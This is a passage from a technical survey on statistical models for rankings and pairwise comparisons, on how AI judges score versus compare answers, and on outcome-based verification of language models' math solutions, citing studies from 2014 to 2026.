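Keeping only neighbouring pairs from each ranking gives too much weight to upsets. When A is above C, B often comes between them, so they are neighbours in only 55% of those rankings. When C is above A, they are neighbours in 75%. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that keeping only neighbours gives consistent estimates only if all the items are equally good. The error in the last row is harder to catch, because a Bradley-Terry model fits those pairs perfectly and a test of fit would not detect it.

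*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives the general rule that an analyst who keeps a comparison between an item and one ranked below it must also keep the higher item's comparisons with every other item ranked below it, and weight them all equally.

When a ranking is incomplete, the rule can force the analyst to discard some pairs. Suppose a judge puts one item first, leaves the next three unordered, and ranks the last two fifth and sixth. This ranking implies 12 pairs, but only six are safe to use. In five of them the first item beats each of the others, and in the sixth the fifth item beats the last. Because the judge did not order the middle three items, the analyst has to discard the six pairs in which they beat the last two.

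Weights also affect precision. Khetan and Oh weight each item's comparisons with those below it by 1 divided by the number of items below it. In a ranking of four, the top item's three pairs get a weight of 1/3 each, the second item's two pairs get 1/2 each, and the last pair gets 1. In simulations with 1,024 items, where each judge saw 128 and ranked only the best few, estimates using these weights were as accurate as those from the full likelihood, while estimates using equal weights were less accurate.

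In other cases, splitting a ranking loses accuracy but saves computation. If a judge reports only which item came tenth and which nine were above it, computing the exact likelihood requires summing over all 9!, or 362,880, possible orders of those nine. Splitting avoids this sum, and Khetan and Oh's bounds imply that it increases the squared error by at most a factor of about the item's position, here ten, apart from logarithmic terms.

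Some incomplete rankings contain no pairs that can be used without biasing the estimates. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives an example, built partly from star ratings, that implies 12 pairs among six items, none of them usable. The paper's solution is to split the ranking into larger pieces, such as "these two items are above the other four", and calculate the exact probability of each piece. Larger pieces preserve more information, but their probabilities take longer to compute.

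All of this assumes that the Plackett-Luce model is correct. When it isn't, splitting rankings into pairs and using the full likelihood can converge on different answers. On simulated rankings, Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that keeping every pair was about as accurate as a standard likelihood algorithm. On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the likelihood algorithm did better, which they attribute to the model fitting those data poorly. But they used that algorithm's estimate from all 5,000 rankings as the correct answer, so the test doesn't show which method better reflects what people like.

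### Best only, best and worst, or the top few

A judge doesn't have to rank the whole list. The next table gives the standard error of the gap between two items under Plackett-Luce, for 100 judgments of four items of nearly equal quality. These values apply when the analyst uses the exact likelihood.

| What the judge reports | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The better of two items, chosen at random from the four | 0.346 |
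| The best of the four | 0.283 |
| The best two, in order | 0.206 |
| The best and the worst | 0.183 |
| The full ranking | 0.177 |

Naming the best and worst of three items gives the full ranking. With four items, it leaves the middle two unordered but is almost as precise as a full ranking. Splitting a four-item judgment into pairs gives five pairs, but only the three that involve the best item satisfy Khetan and Oh's rule. Using just those three raises the standard error to 0.283, the same as if the judge had named only the best item. The exact likelihood of the whole judgment is easy to calculate, because it is the sum of the probabilities of just two possible orders.

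Lengthening the list helps little if the judge names only the winner. When items are nearly equal, picking the best of any number of them is at most twice as informative as one pairwise comparison. Saha and Gopalan (2019) find a similar limit in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, which bounds the number of queries needed to find the best item in a pool. Showing more items at once substantially reduces the bound only if a few items are much better than the rest. Asking for the top m items in order, instead of just the winner, reduces the bound by a factor of m. This is roughly consistent with the table, where asking for the best two instead of the best one cuts the variance by 47%.

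Longer rankings can make it hard to calculate how uncertain the estimates are. Han and Xu's formula for the standard error of a full-ranking estimate has to include every possible order of the items. They did not use this estimate in their analysis of horse races because the races had up to 14 runners, and 14 runners can finish in about 87 billion orders.

### What a third item reveals

Anonymous pairwise verdicts can't show whether a 50–50 split comes from noise or from groups with opposite tastes, but choices among three items sometimes can. In each of the populations below, verdicts on every pair of answers split 50–50.

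| Population | A best of three | B best of three | C best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks at random | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Impressions of A and B have a correlation of 0.8 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 42.8% |
| Half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the second population, A and B are similar, like the two red buses. A judge who likes one at a given moment usually likes the other too, so A and B split the same first choices. In the third population, every judge sees B as a compromise, and none ranks it first.

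Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove general results for the second kind of case. They use the general form of Thurstone's model, in which the impressions of all the items follow a joint normal distribution with unknown means and correlations. With three or more items, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations give the same pairwise win rates, but only one combination fits the probabilities of the possible orders within every set of three items. They fix the scale's zero point and unit, and assume that the noise doesn't make one difference between items exactly predictable from the others. An influence that raises or lowers every item equally still can't be detected, because it never changes their order.

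Pairwise comparisons and choices of the best of three are enough to work out the probability of each order, so the judge doesn't have to rank the three items. In the running example, B beats C 64.6% of the time and is the best of the three 29.7% of the time. When B beats C but isn't the best, A must be, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 64.6% − 29.7% = 34.9%.

The number of rankings needed to learn the correlations grows roughly with the square of the number of items, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Their guarantee also depends on the probability of the least likely order of any three items. If that probability halves, the number of rankings it requires rises by a factor of more than 2²⁴, or almost 17 million. The theorem therefore shows that the correlations can be learned, but it isn't a practical guide to how many rankings to collect.

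The third population is an example of hidden annotator types, which Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) study in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that people score answers on known features, such as relevance and style, but weight those features differently. If half of the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair of answers splits 50–50, whatever the weights are. Uneven groups can also be impossible to identify from pairwise results, since a population split 70–30 between opposite weights gives the same results as one in which 40% have the first set of weights and 60% are indifferent.

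A theorem from 2012 by Fox and colleagues, which Chidambaram and colleagues restate, shows that one choice per person from three or more answers is enough to determine the distribution of weights in an unlimited population. Besides Gumbel noise and rewards that are weighted sums of the features, it requires that

- very large weights are rare enough (normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify);
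- the features of the answers vary in every direction around zero;
- a person's weights are unrelated to the answers that person sees.

The result depends heavily on the second condition. A proof co-authored by Piech and Xia shows that rankings of the same three items can't in general identify a mixture of two Plackett-Luce populations, while rankings of four can. Three are enough in the theorem restated by Chidambaram and colleagues because the answers change from one choice to the next and their known features link the choices.

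Chidambaram and colleagues also show that pairs can determine one person's weights if that person compares enough varied pairs, so three-way choices aren't the only solution, despite the phrase "the necessity of ternary preferences" in the paper's subtitle. The person has to compare at least as many varied pairs as there are features, and that number could be very large for a realistic reward model.

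They tested the idea on simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who chose among short phrases describing behaviour. Each annotator made one choice. Their method, which sorts annotators into types and trains a language model for each type, was tested on held-out pairs:

| Training data and method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
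| Choices between two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| True types known, large dataset | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third phrase improved accuracy with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy was still far below what was possible when the types were known. Some of the gain may have come simply because a choice among three items gives more information than a choice between two, even when everyone has the same tastes.

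Splitting the rankings into pairs loses the information that distinguishes these populations. Han and Xu show that fitting qualities to all the pairs makes each item's average predicted rank equal its average actual rank. In the first and third populations of the 50–50 example, and perhaps the second, each answer has an average rank of 2, so the fitted qualities are identical. Only the full orders show that B is always second in the third population.

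### Agreement between rankings

The most common measure of agreement between two rankings is *Kendall's tau*. For m items without ties, Azari Soufiani and colleagues define it as

τ = 1 − 2K / (m(m − 1)/2),

where K is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of lists in which the judge puts the correct item first. The two measures can disagree. Suppose there is a fourth answer, D, and the correct order is A, B, C, D:

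| Judge's order | Pairs reversed | Kendall's tau | Top item correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 1 | 0.67 | no |
| A, B, D, C | 1 | 0.67 | yes |
| A, D, C, B | 3 | 0 | yes |

A developer who keeps only the best answer should measure top-1 accuracy, and the last judge's mistakes would not matter. Someone who trains a reward model on the whole ranking would prefer either of the first two judges. Top-1 accuracy also depends on the length of the list, because a random guess is right 25% of the time with four items and 10% with ten.

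Both measures fall when the items are close in quality, even if the judge is unbiased. A judge who follows Plackett-Luce exactly, with the true qualities of A, B and C, has an average tau of only 0.37 and puts A first 54% of the time. A low figure may mean the list was difficult, so an analyst should compare judges on the same lists.

### AI judges and the order of the list

An AI judge that favours an answer because of its position in the prompt can also do so when ranking a list. Suppose the judge adds 0.4 to the quality of whichever answer comes first. It then ranks A top 63.7% of the time when A comes first, 47.2% when B does and 50.0% when C does. Without the bonus, it would rank A top 54.1% of the time.

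Showing a pair in both orders balances position, but five items have 120 possible orders. Rotating the list so that each item appears once in each position takes only five presentations. In the example with three answers, rotation gives A an average of 53.6%, close to the unbiased figure. Rotation doesn't balance which items appear next to each other, so random shuffling is safer if an answer's neighbours affect its rank. If the analyst records each order, the model can also include a bonus for each position, as Bradley-Terry can for pairs.

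The best length for a list depends on how much harder judging becomes as the list grows. For four items of nearly equal quality, one full ranking gives about as much information as 3.8 comparisons of random pairs if the noise stays the same. If ranking four items at once doubles the noise, the variance rises fourfold and the ranking gives slightly less information than a single comparison.

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that can read images, rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to completing its task. They trained reward models on the rankings and used those models to train the robot. In each of three tasks, at least one list length did about as well as the pairwise methods or better, and the best Plackett-Luce setting reached an average success rate of 86%.

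This is weaker evidence for lists than it appears, because ranking had three chances to produce a good result, one for each list length, and pairwise comparison had only one. Success also depends on how well the robot learns from its rewards, so it doesn't directly measure how accurately the AI model ranks. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter could put the same two images in lists of different lengths and check how often the model orders them correctly. Shuffling each list would keep position from distorting the result.

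## Experiments that ask the same question in different formats

If a judge scores A, B and C at 8, 5 and 3, we can work out that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, but we can't recover the scores from those three comparisons. Scores should therefore carry at least as much information as comparisons. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, a rule in information theory that no calculation on a set of data can add information about the underlying quantity.

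The rule covers comparisons calculated from recorded scores. A judge who sees two answers side by side may compare them without scoring either one first. Suppose the judge's impressions of two answers are 7.4 and 6.6, but the scale allows only whole numbers. Both answers get a 7, but the judge can still prefer the first in a direct comparison. Experimenters test whether this matters in practice by giving judges the same items in different formats.

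### Seven tasks in two formats

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven such experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, randomly assigned to one of two versions. In one version, workers answered every question with a number, and in the other, they saw the questions in pairs and picked the question with the larger answer.

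Shah and colleagues then turned the numbers into choices by comparing workers' answers to consecutive questions. They counted a tie as half an error, the average result of breaking the tie with a coin toss.

| Task | Errors, direct comparison | Errors, choices from scores | Time, comparison | Time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
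| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "errors" are the rates at which workers disagreed with each other.

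Direct comparison did better in all seven tasks, though by only 2 points for taglines. For city distances the gap was 29 points, and the choices calculated from scores were little better than guesses. If workers had compared items by scoring each one first, the two error columns would be about the same. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare in this way, so the data processing inequality doesn't apply. A worker may be sure that Boston is farther from Los Angeles than from New York, but still guess fewer miles for Los Angeles when estimating each distance separately.

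Scoring also took between 1.4 and 3.6 times as long. These ratios compare times for a whole task, so they apply to single judgments only if both versions asked for the same number of answers.

### How much noise a comparison can afford

A comparison can be more reliable than a score and still be less useful, because it records only which item won. Shah and colleagues weigh these two effects in a theorem about d items and n judgments. If judges score every item equally often and the noise in each score has standard deviation σ_s, the expected squared error per item is

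dσ_s² / n.

For comparisons they use Thurstone's Case V, with noise of standard deviation σ_c in the difference between two items and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. If all qualities lie between −B and B, and n is large enough, the error of the best possible method lies between

0.0008κ × dσ_c² / n and (5/κ²) × dσ_c² / n,

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_c)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_c)).

Both formats have an error proportional to d/n. Doubling the number of items or halving the number of judgments therefore doubles the error of both, and the better format is the one with low enough noise per judgment. We can't work out how low from the theorem, because its upper bound is 400,000 times its lower bound even when κ takes its largest possible value, 1/4.

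A standard large-sample calculation puts the error from comparisons at about (π/4) × dσ_c²/n for many items of nearly equal quality, so comparisons are more accurate than scores if σ_c is less than about 1.13σ_s. A judge who compared two items by first scoring each one, with independent errors, would have σ_c = √2 × σ_s, or about 1.41σ_s, and would need 57% more comparisons than scores for the same accuracy. Comparing the items directly would have to reduce σ_c by at least a fifth from that level to be more accurate than scoring.

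This requirement is easier to meet when a format is faster. A format that takes half as long per judgment can have 1.41 times the noise and still produce the same error in the same working time. Differences in judge severity also favor comparisons, because they increase σ_s when different people score different items.

Shah and colleagues checked the theory on the three tasks with suitable data. They drew five workers at random from each format, estimated all the items from those workers' answers, and repeated this 100 times.

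| | Spelling | City distances | Piano notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, comparisons | 0.358 | 0.168 | 0.444 |
| Squared error, scores | 0.350 | 0.330 | 0.508 |
| Kendall's tau, comparisons | 0.277 | 0.547 | 0.513 |
| Kendall's tau, scores | 0.129 | 0.085 | 0.304 |

Comparisons halved the squared error for city distances, where individual comparisons had also been far more reliable. Scores did better for spelling, but only by 0.008, far less than the variation between draws (standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.21). Comparisons gave the better order in all three tasks.

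Part of the advantage may come from the method of estimation. Each score estimate is an average of five raw numbers, so one wildly wrong guess of a distance could distort it. Shah and colleagues also rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, which removes the level and unit that only scores provide. They advise collecting a few judgments in each format on items with known answers, and measuring the noise before choosing a format.

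### Agreement within a prompt

The Turk workers compared their own answers to similar questions, but AI judges usually score answers to thousands of different prompts. A single correlation with human scores then mixes the ability to tell which prompts get good answers with the ability to tell which answer to a given prompt is best. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) separated the two.

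GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. All the answers came from Llama models, and two of the four came from the same model with the same instructions. Each answer already had a reference score in the data, which Landesberg treated as its true quality. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores lowered the correlation to 0.27.

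Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Agreement within prompts therefore contributed just

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

to the overall 0.47. Suppose someone replaced every GPT-5 score with the average for its prompt, so that all four answers always tied. The overall correlation would be about 0.48. A developer who checked only that number would see nothing wrong with a judge that couldn't tell any two answers apart.

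For best-of-N sampling, the developer needs to know how much better the chosen answer is than a random one. Landesberg measures this by *recovery*:

(quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice).

GPT-5's scores recovered 21.0% of the possible gain and identified the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time. Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied.

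Two changes raised the overall correlation without improving the choice among similar answers. Adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt raised the correlation to 0.82, because the bad answers were easy to spot. In a separate test of five judges, converting each judge's scores to the reference scale with an increasing function raised the correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, since such a conversion can't change which answer has the highest score.

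Landesberg then gave 7,000 pairs of answers to the same GPT-5 model as comparisons, with a tie option.

| | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when there is a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovered gain, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

These figures are inflated for both formats, because 500 of the pairs were controls with one deliberately unhelpful answer. The controls can't explain the difference between the formats, though. If both formats got every control pair right and scoring did no worse than guessing on the rest, the controls supplied at most 21.1% of the available gain. Comparison would then still have recovered at least half of the gain on the other pairs.

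Results for the best of four answers are less clear. On 3,741 prompts, combining whatever comparisons were available raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. But the judge had compared all six pairs for only 0.02% of these prompts, so Landesberg calls the result exploratory. In a smaller test with every pair compared, scores did better:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, four scores | Recovery, six comparisons |
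|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as much text. They may have done poorly partly because counting wins produces a coarse scale too. Four answers share only six wins, so two or three can easily tie for first. The samples are small, and GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% of the gain here but 21.0% in the main benchmark, so something besides the format must differ between the two tests. Still, judging each pair better evidently doesn't guarantee a better choice from a larger set.

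### Unstable winners between similar answers

When two answers get the same score, a comparison that picks a winner is useful only if that answer is actually better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. These reversals were concentrated in certain questions, averaging 2.9% for 14 of them and 23.6% for the other 15. The order of the answers varied at random between trials, so these figures include both position bias and ordinary noise.

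When the judges scored the same answers on a 10-point scale, the average gap was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Neither judge scored one system's answers significantly higher across the 29 questions. The paper concludes that comparison can amplify differences that don't exist.

The scores don't establish that the answers were equal, however. The significance test asks whether one system scored higher overall, so an advantage on one question can cancel a disadvantage on another. For a single pair, 50 scores per answer with a typical noise of 0.6 points give a standard error of

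0.6 × √(2/50) = 0.12,

which makes a gap of 0.36 three standard errors wide. Both sets of answers also averaged above 9 out of 10, where scores have little room to differ. Some of the pairs may have had a small real difference that both formats detected. The instability is better supported than the claim about its cause. To match the majority of 50 verdicts with 95% probability, a judge needed 11 repetitions on average, and on the hardest questions even 50 were not enough.

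Repeating a comparison doesn't help if it draws attention to features unrelated to quality. Landesberg cites work by Jeong and colleagues in which comparing answers amplified the biases of AI judges. Suppose a judge gives the longer of two equally good answers a bonus of 0.3 in the Bradley-Terry model. The longer answer then wins 57% of the time, or 65% if seeing the answers side by side doubles the bonus. If the judge instead scores each answer separately on a coarse scale, rounding will often remove a bonus of 0.3 and leave a tie.

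Landesberg's data also show why breaking ties is not evidence that a judge has become better at recognizing quality. When a conversion of the five judges' scores also took answer length into account, recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points on average, but agreement with the reference about which answer was better fell by 3.7.

### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

Two studies measured how often an AI judge's scores and comparisons conflict. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025, a different team from Wang, Zhang and Choi) used 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from two chatbot benchmarks. Each judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 and compared each pair in both orders. A pair counted as a tie if the two orders gave different verdicts.

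The formats conflicted on 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for the small Llama-3.2-3B. These conflicts include reversals, pairs with equal scores and a clear winner, and pairs with different scores that tied in the comparison. Even a judge with perfectly consistent impressions would give equal scores to many pairs that have a clear winner, because a five-point scale can't record small differences.

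Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found still higher rates in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They built a test called Sage from 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while a single model wrote all six in the hard version. Thirteen AI judges compared every pair of answers to each question and also scored every answer twice. Feng and colleagues then checked whether the answer with the higher average score had also won the comparison.

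| Judge | Scores and comparisons agree, easy | Scores and comparisons agree, hard | Verdict changes when order is reversed, easy | Verdict changes when order is reversed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 78% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69% | 33% | 7% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 40% | 22% | 57% |

GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement between formats in both versions. On the hard questions, the lowest rate among the thirteen judges was 20%. If every judgment picked a winner, two unrelated formats would agree half the time by chance, so ties probably explain much of these low figures.

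A model's verdicts can also be stable within one format without matching its verdicts in another. Gemini-2.5-Pro changed its verdict less often than GPT-5-Chat when the answers swapped places, but its scores matched its comparisons less often. On easy safety questions, Gemini reversed 10% of its verdicts, yet its scores and comparisons agreed on 34% of pairs. If many of those answers were acceptable refusals that earned the same score, a stable preference for one of them would count as a conflict between the formats.

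When twenty graduate-level annotators compared answers to 50 of the questions, their verdicts also conflicted between the two orders, for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people and can't be compared directly with the AI judges' rates.

### Which contradictions affect a ranking

Someone ranking a large pool of items can tolerate many of these conflicts. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue this from the Bradley-Terry model in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. If two items differ in quality by 0.1, the better one wins 52.5% of the time, and reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by only 0.1. If they differ by 3, the better one wins 95.3% of the time, and a reversal changes the log-likelihood by 3. Under the model, verdicts on close pairs should be unstable, and they average out as comparisons accumulate.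 But a judge who repeatedly gets distant pairs wrong moves items far from their correct places.

The first test was a simulation of judges who agreed with human verdicts equally often but made their mistakes on different pairs. The more of their mistakes fell on distant pairs, the worse the final ranking became.

Six AI judges then compared texts within two human-rated collections, one of 200 school reading passages and one of 200 student essays. They ranked the passages by ease of understanding. When the order of the passages in a pair was reversed, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict for only 22% of pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano kept it for 78%. Yet their final rankings were almost equally close to the human one, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma could seldom decide between similar passages, and in most of its inconsistent verdicts it chose whichever came first. Presenting both orders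 therefore turned those verdicts into ties instead of errors.

Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. Consistency on all pairs had a correlation of 0.56, which was not statistically significant. Twelve points from only six judges are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, so the evidence that distant pairs are important is stronger than the evidence that overall consistency is uninformative.

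The argument also depends on how much the items differ in quality. In best-of-N sampling, all the candidates may be similarly good, so the judge has no widely separated pairs to rely on. Misranking two nearly equal answers does little harm by itself, but a developer pays for 32 samples to get those small improvements. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more on leaderboards where the best systems perform alike.

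### Scores with more grades against rankings

Search engineers have also asked whether an AI model should grade each document separately or see several and put them in order. Many earlier experiments favoured ordering, but they often allowed only two grades, relevant and not relevant. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with up to 11 grades.

The metric is NDCG@10, which scores the first ten documents in a search result, gives more credit for relevant documents near the top, and equals 1 for a perfect result. The averages below weight ten public datasets equally, with GPT-4o as the judge. In the ranking method, the model orders overlapping groups of documents, starting from the bottom of the list.

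| Format | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 2 grades | 0.527 |
| 3 grades | 0.558 |
| 5 grades | 0.568 |
| 7 grades | 0.574 |
| 11 grades | 0.571 |
| Ranking | 0.585 |

Going from two grades to seven closed about four-fifths of the gap. Most of the improvement came from adding a third grade, and 11 grades did no better than seven. On Touché, one of the ten datasets, results got steadily worse as grades were added, from 0.427 with two grades to 0.359 with 11.

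Godfrey and colleagues ran the comparison with four AI models, for a total of 40 combinations of model and dataset. With 11 grades, ranking was significantly better in only nine combinations, all from three datasets. The other 31 showed no reliable advantage for ranking, though this doesn't establish that the formats are equal.

The public datasets may also have been in the models' training data, so Godfrey and colleagues built two private datasets of tax and accounting searches, which experts labelled for relevance after the models' training had ended. On these datasets, ranking did significantly better than grading for every model, though usually by a small margin. The choice of documents and searches seems to matter more than the choice of model. Grading is more efficient, since ranking used about 3.4 times as much text and a system can grade all the documents at the same time.

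### Separating the explanations

Comparisons may outperform scores because grades are too coarse, because comparing requires the judge to choose, or because a second answer provides context. The formats may also conflict just because the answers are almost equally good.

Coarse grades account for part of the conflict between scores and comparisons. When Wang and colleagues replaced the five-point scale with a 100-point one in the TrustJudge experiments, the conflict rate fell from 23.3% to 17.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 24.0% for GPT-4o. Averaging over the judge's probabilities for each of the 100 scores lowered the rates further, to 14.9% and 22.6%. Together, the two changes removed about a third of Llama's conflicts and a fifth of GPT-4o's, so most of the conflicts had another source.

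Landesberg's data also suggest that breaking ties is not enough. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Landesberg also rounded the original scores to 20 levels and found no change in recovery. The judge was already using only about 20 levels, so this test can't rule out that coarse scores limit recovery.

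Forced choice is a poor explanation for Landesberg's main result, since GPT-5 could declare a tie and seldom did. Most of the tied scores also weren't true near-ties. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference scores differed. GPT-5's comparisons were correct for 78.5% of these pairs, from 66.3% for the smallest differences to 94.1% for the largest. A judge forced to choose between answers it couldn't tell apart would be right half the time. However, these pairs leave out answers with equal reference scores, so they don't show how often GPT-5 picks a winner when neither answer is better. Measuring the effect of forcing a choice would require presenting the same pairs with and without a tie option.

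The effect of near-ties is clearer in Sage. For all thirteen judges, scores and comparisons agreed less often in the hard version, where one model had written all the answers. Annotators also took 10.4 minutes per pair in that version, instead of 7.3.

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from pair to pair, so they had each judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. Reversals after a change of order fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to make a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. Shifting criteria therefore explain some of the instability, but most of it remained even with a fixed rubric.

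Godfrey and colleagues also tested the effect of context by asking models to grade documents while ranking them. The rankings were about as good as before. But in 17 of the 40 combinations, the grades were significantly worse at separating relevant from irrelevant documents than grades given to one document at a time, whichever of two ranking methods the model used. They were significantly better in 10. Seeing other documents can evidently help a model rank them without helping it judge whether each one is relevant.

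A more direct test would show a judge two answers together and ask for a separate score for each on a fine scale, a method Wang, Zhang and Choi call pairwise scoring. The judge would see both answers without having to pick a winner. If these scores matched the reference as well as direct comparisons do, seeing both answers would be the likely cause of the advantage of comparisons. If the scores still tied as often as those for answers shown alone, having to choose would be the better explanation.

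## Verdicts on the final result

Some tasks have a result that is easy to check, such as a number or a program that has to pass tests. The judge, often simple software, records 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on such labels as the dominant way to make language models better at mathematics after their initial training.

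The usual probability model treats each label as a single draw:

P(label = 1) = p,

where p is the solver's success rate on the problem, or how often it would reach the correct result over many attempts. If 14 of 20 attempts succeed, the estimate of p is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 percentage points.

People use these labels to estimate three different things: whether a final answer is correct, whether the solution behind it is sound, and how often the solver succeeds. With an accurate check, one label determines whether the answer is correct, and many labels determine the success rate. But no number of labels determines how many solutions are sound. Suppose two solvers attempt the algebra problem many times, and every solution resembles A, B or C:

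| | Like A (sound, correct answer) | Like B (two errors that cancel) | Like C (wrong answer) | Pass rate | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | 70% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Solver 2 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 70% | 20% |

If sound solutions always end in the correct answer, the share of sound solutions can't exceed the pass rate, but it could be as low as 0.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

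Someone has to check the reasoning to find out how many solutions are sound. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on outcome labels. On 146 competition problems, 80.1% of the final answers were correct but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound. About half of the correct answers therefore came from flawed reasoning, including all 13 correct answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

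The gap between how often a model gets the right answer and how often it also proves it correctly varies widely between models. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used judges who had competed in the Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. When a correct answer also needed a correct proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

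Some flawed solutions reach the correct answer by coincidence. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s. In other solutions, a model suddenly writes the correct answer without deriving it. They call this a miracle step, and suspect that the model has often memorized the answer. When they made the model answer without working, the correct answer was among its 64 leading candidates for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws.

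Mang and colleagues also tested stronger models on 32 problems that their own model had solved only through flawed reasoning. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates may be higher than on ordinary problems because of how the 32 were chosen.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used synthetic problems whose solutions a program can check step by step, so that they didn't have to rely on human judgment. They trained small models only on valid solutions. On problems of the same difficulty as those in training, nearly all correct answers came with valid solutions. On the hardest test problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid solutions. More than half of these had no errors in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

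Other models, trained on lightly scrambled solutions, answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly but produced no valid solutions. The model trained on valid solutions answered 58.0% correctly, so the two kinds of training would look about equally good if judged by pass rates alone.

Training on outcomes can still produce mostly sound reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) examined 1,768 correct answers from a model rewarded only for the final answer. It found that 94.6% of the steps were logically supported and that the final answer followed from earlier steps in 89.4% of the solutions. But the solutions averaged 50.5 steps, so the average solution still had between two and three unsupported steps.

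Final answers also no longer distinguish the best models on some contests. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 97% on both AIME and HMMT, two American competitions, yet models still frequently "prove" false statements. A developer can also use a single verdict per solution to judge both the answer and the reasoning. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) pass a solution only if an AI judge finds the answer correct and every step justified. In a check of 200 solutions, these verdicts were 93.5% accurate.

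### Errors in the verdict

A judge can pass work that should fail or reject work that should pass. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that whether a verdict is an error depends on the target. Passing B, for example, is an error only if the target is sound reasoning.

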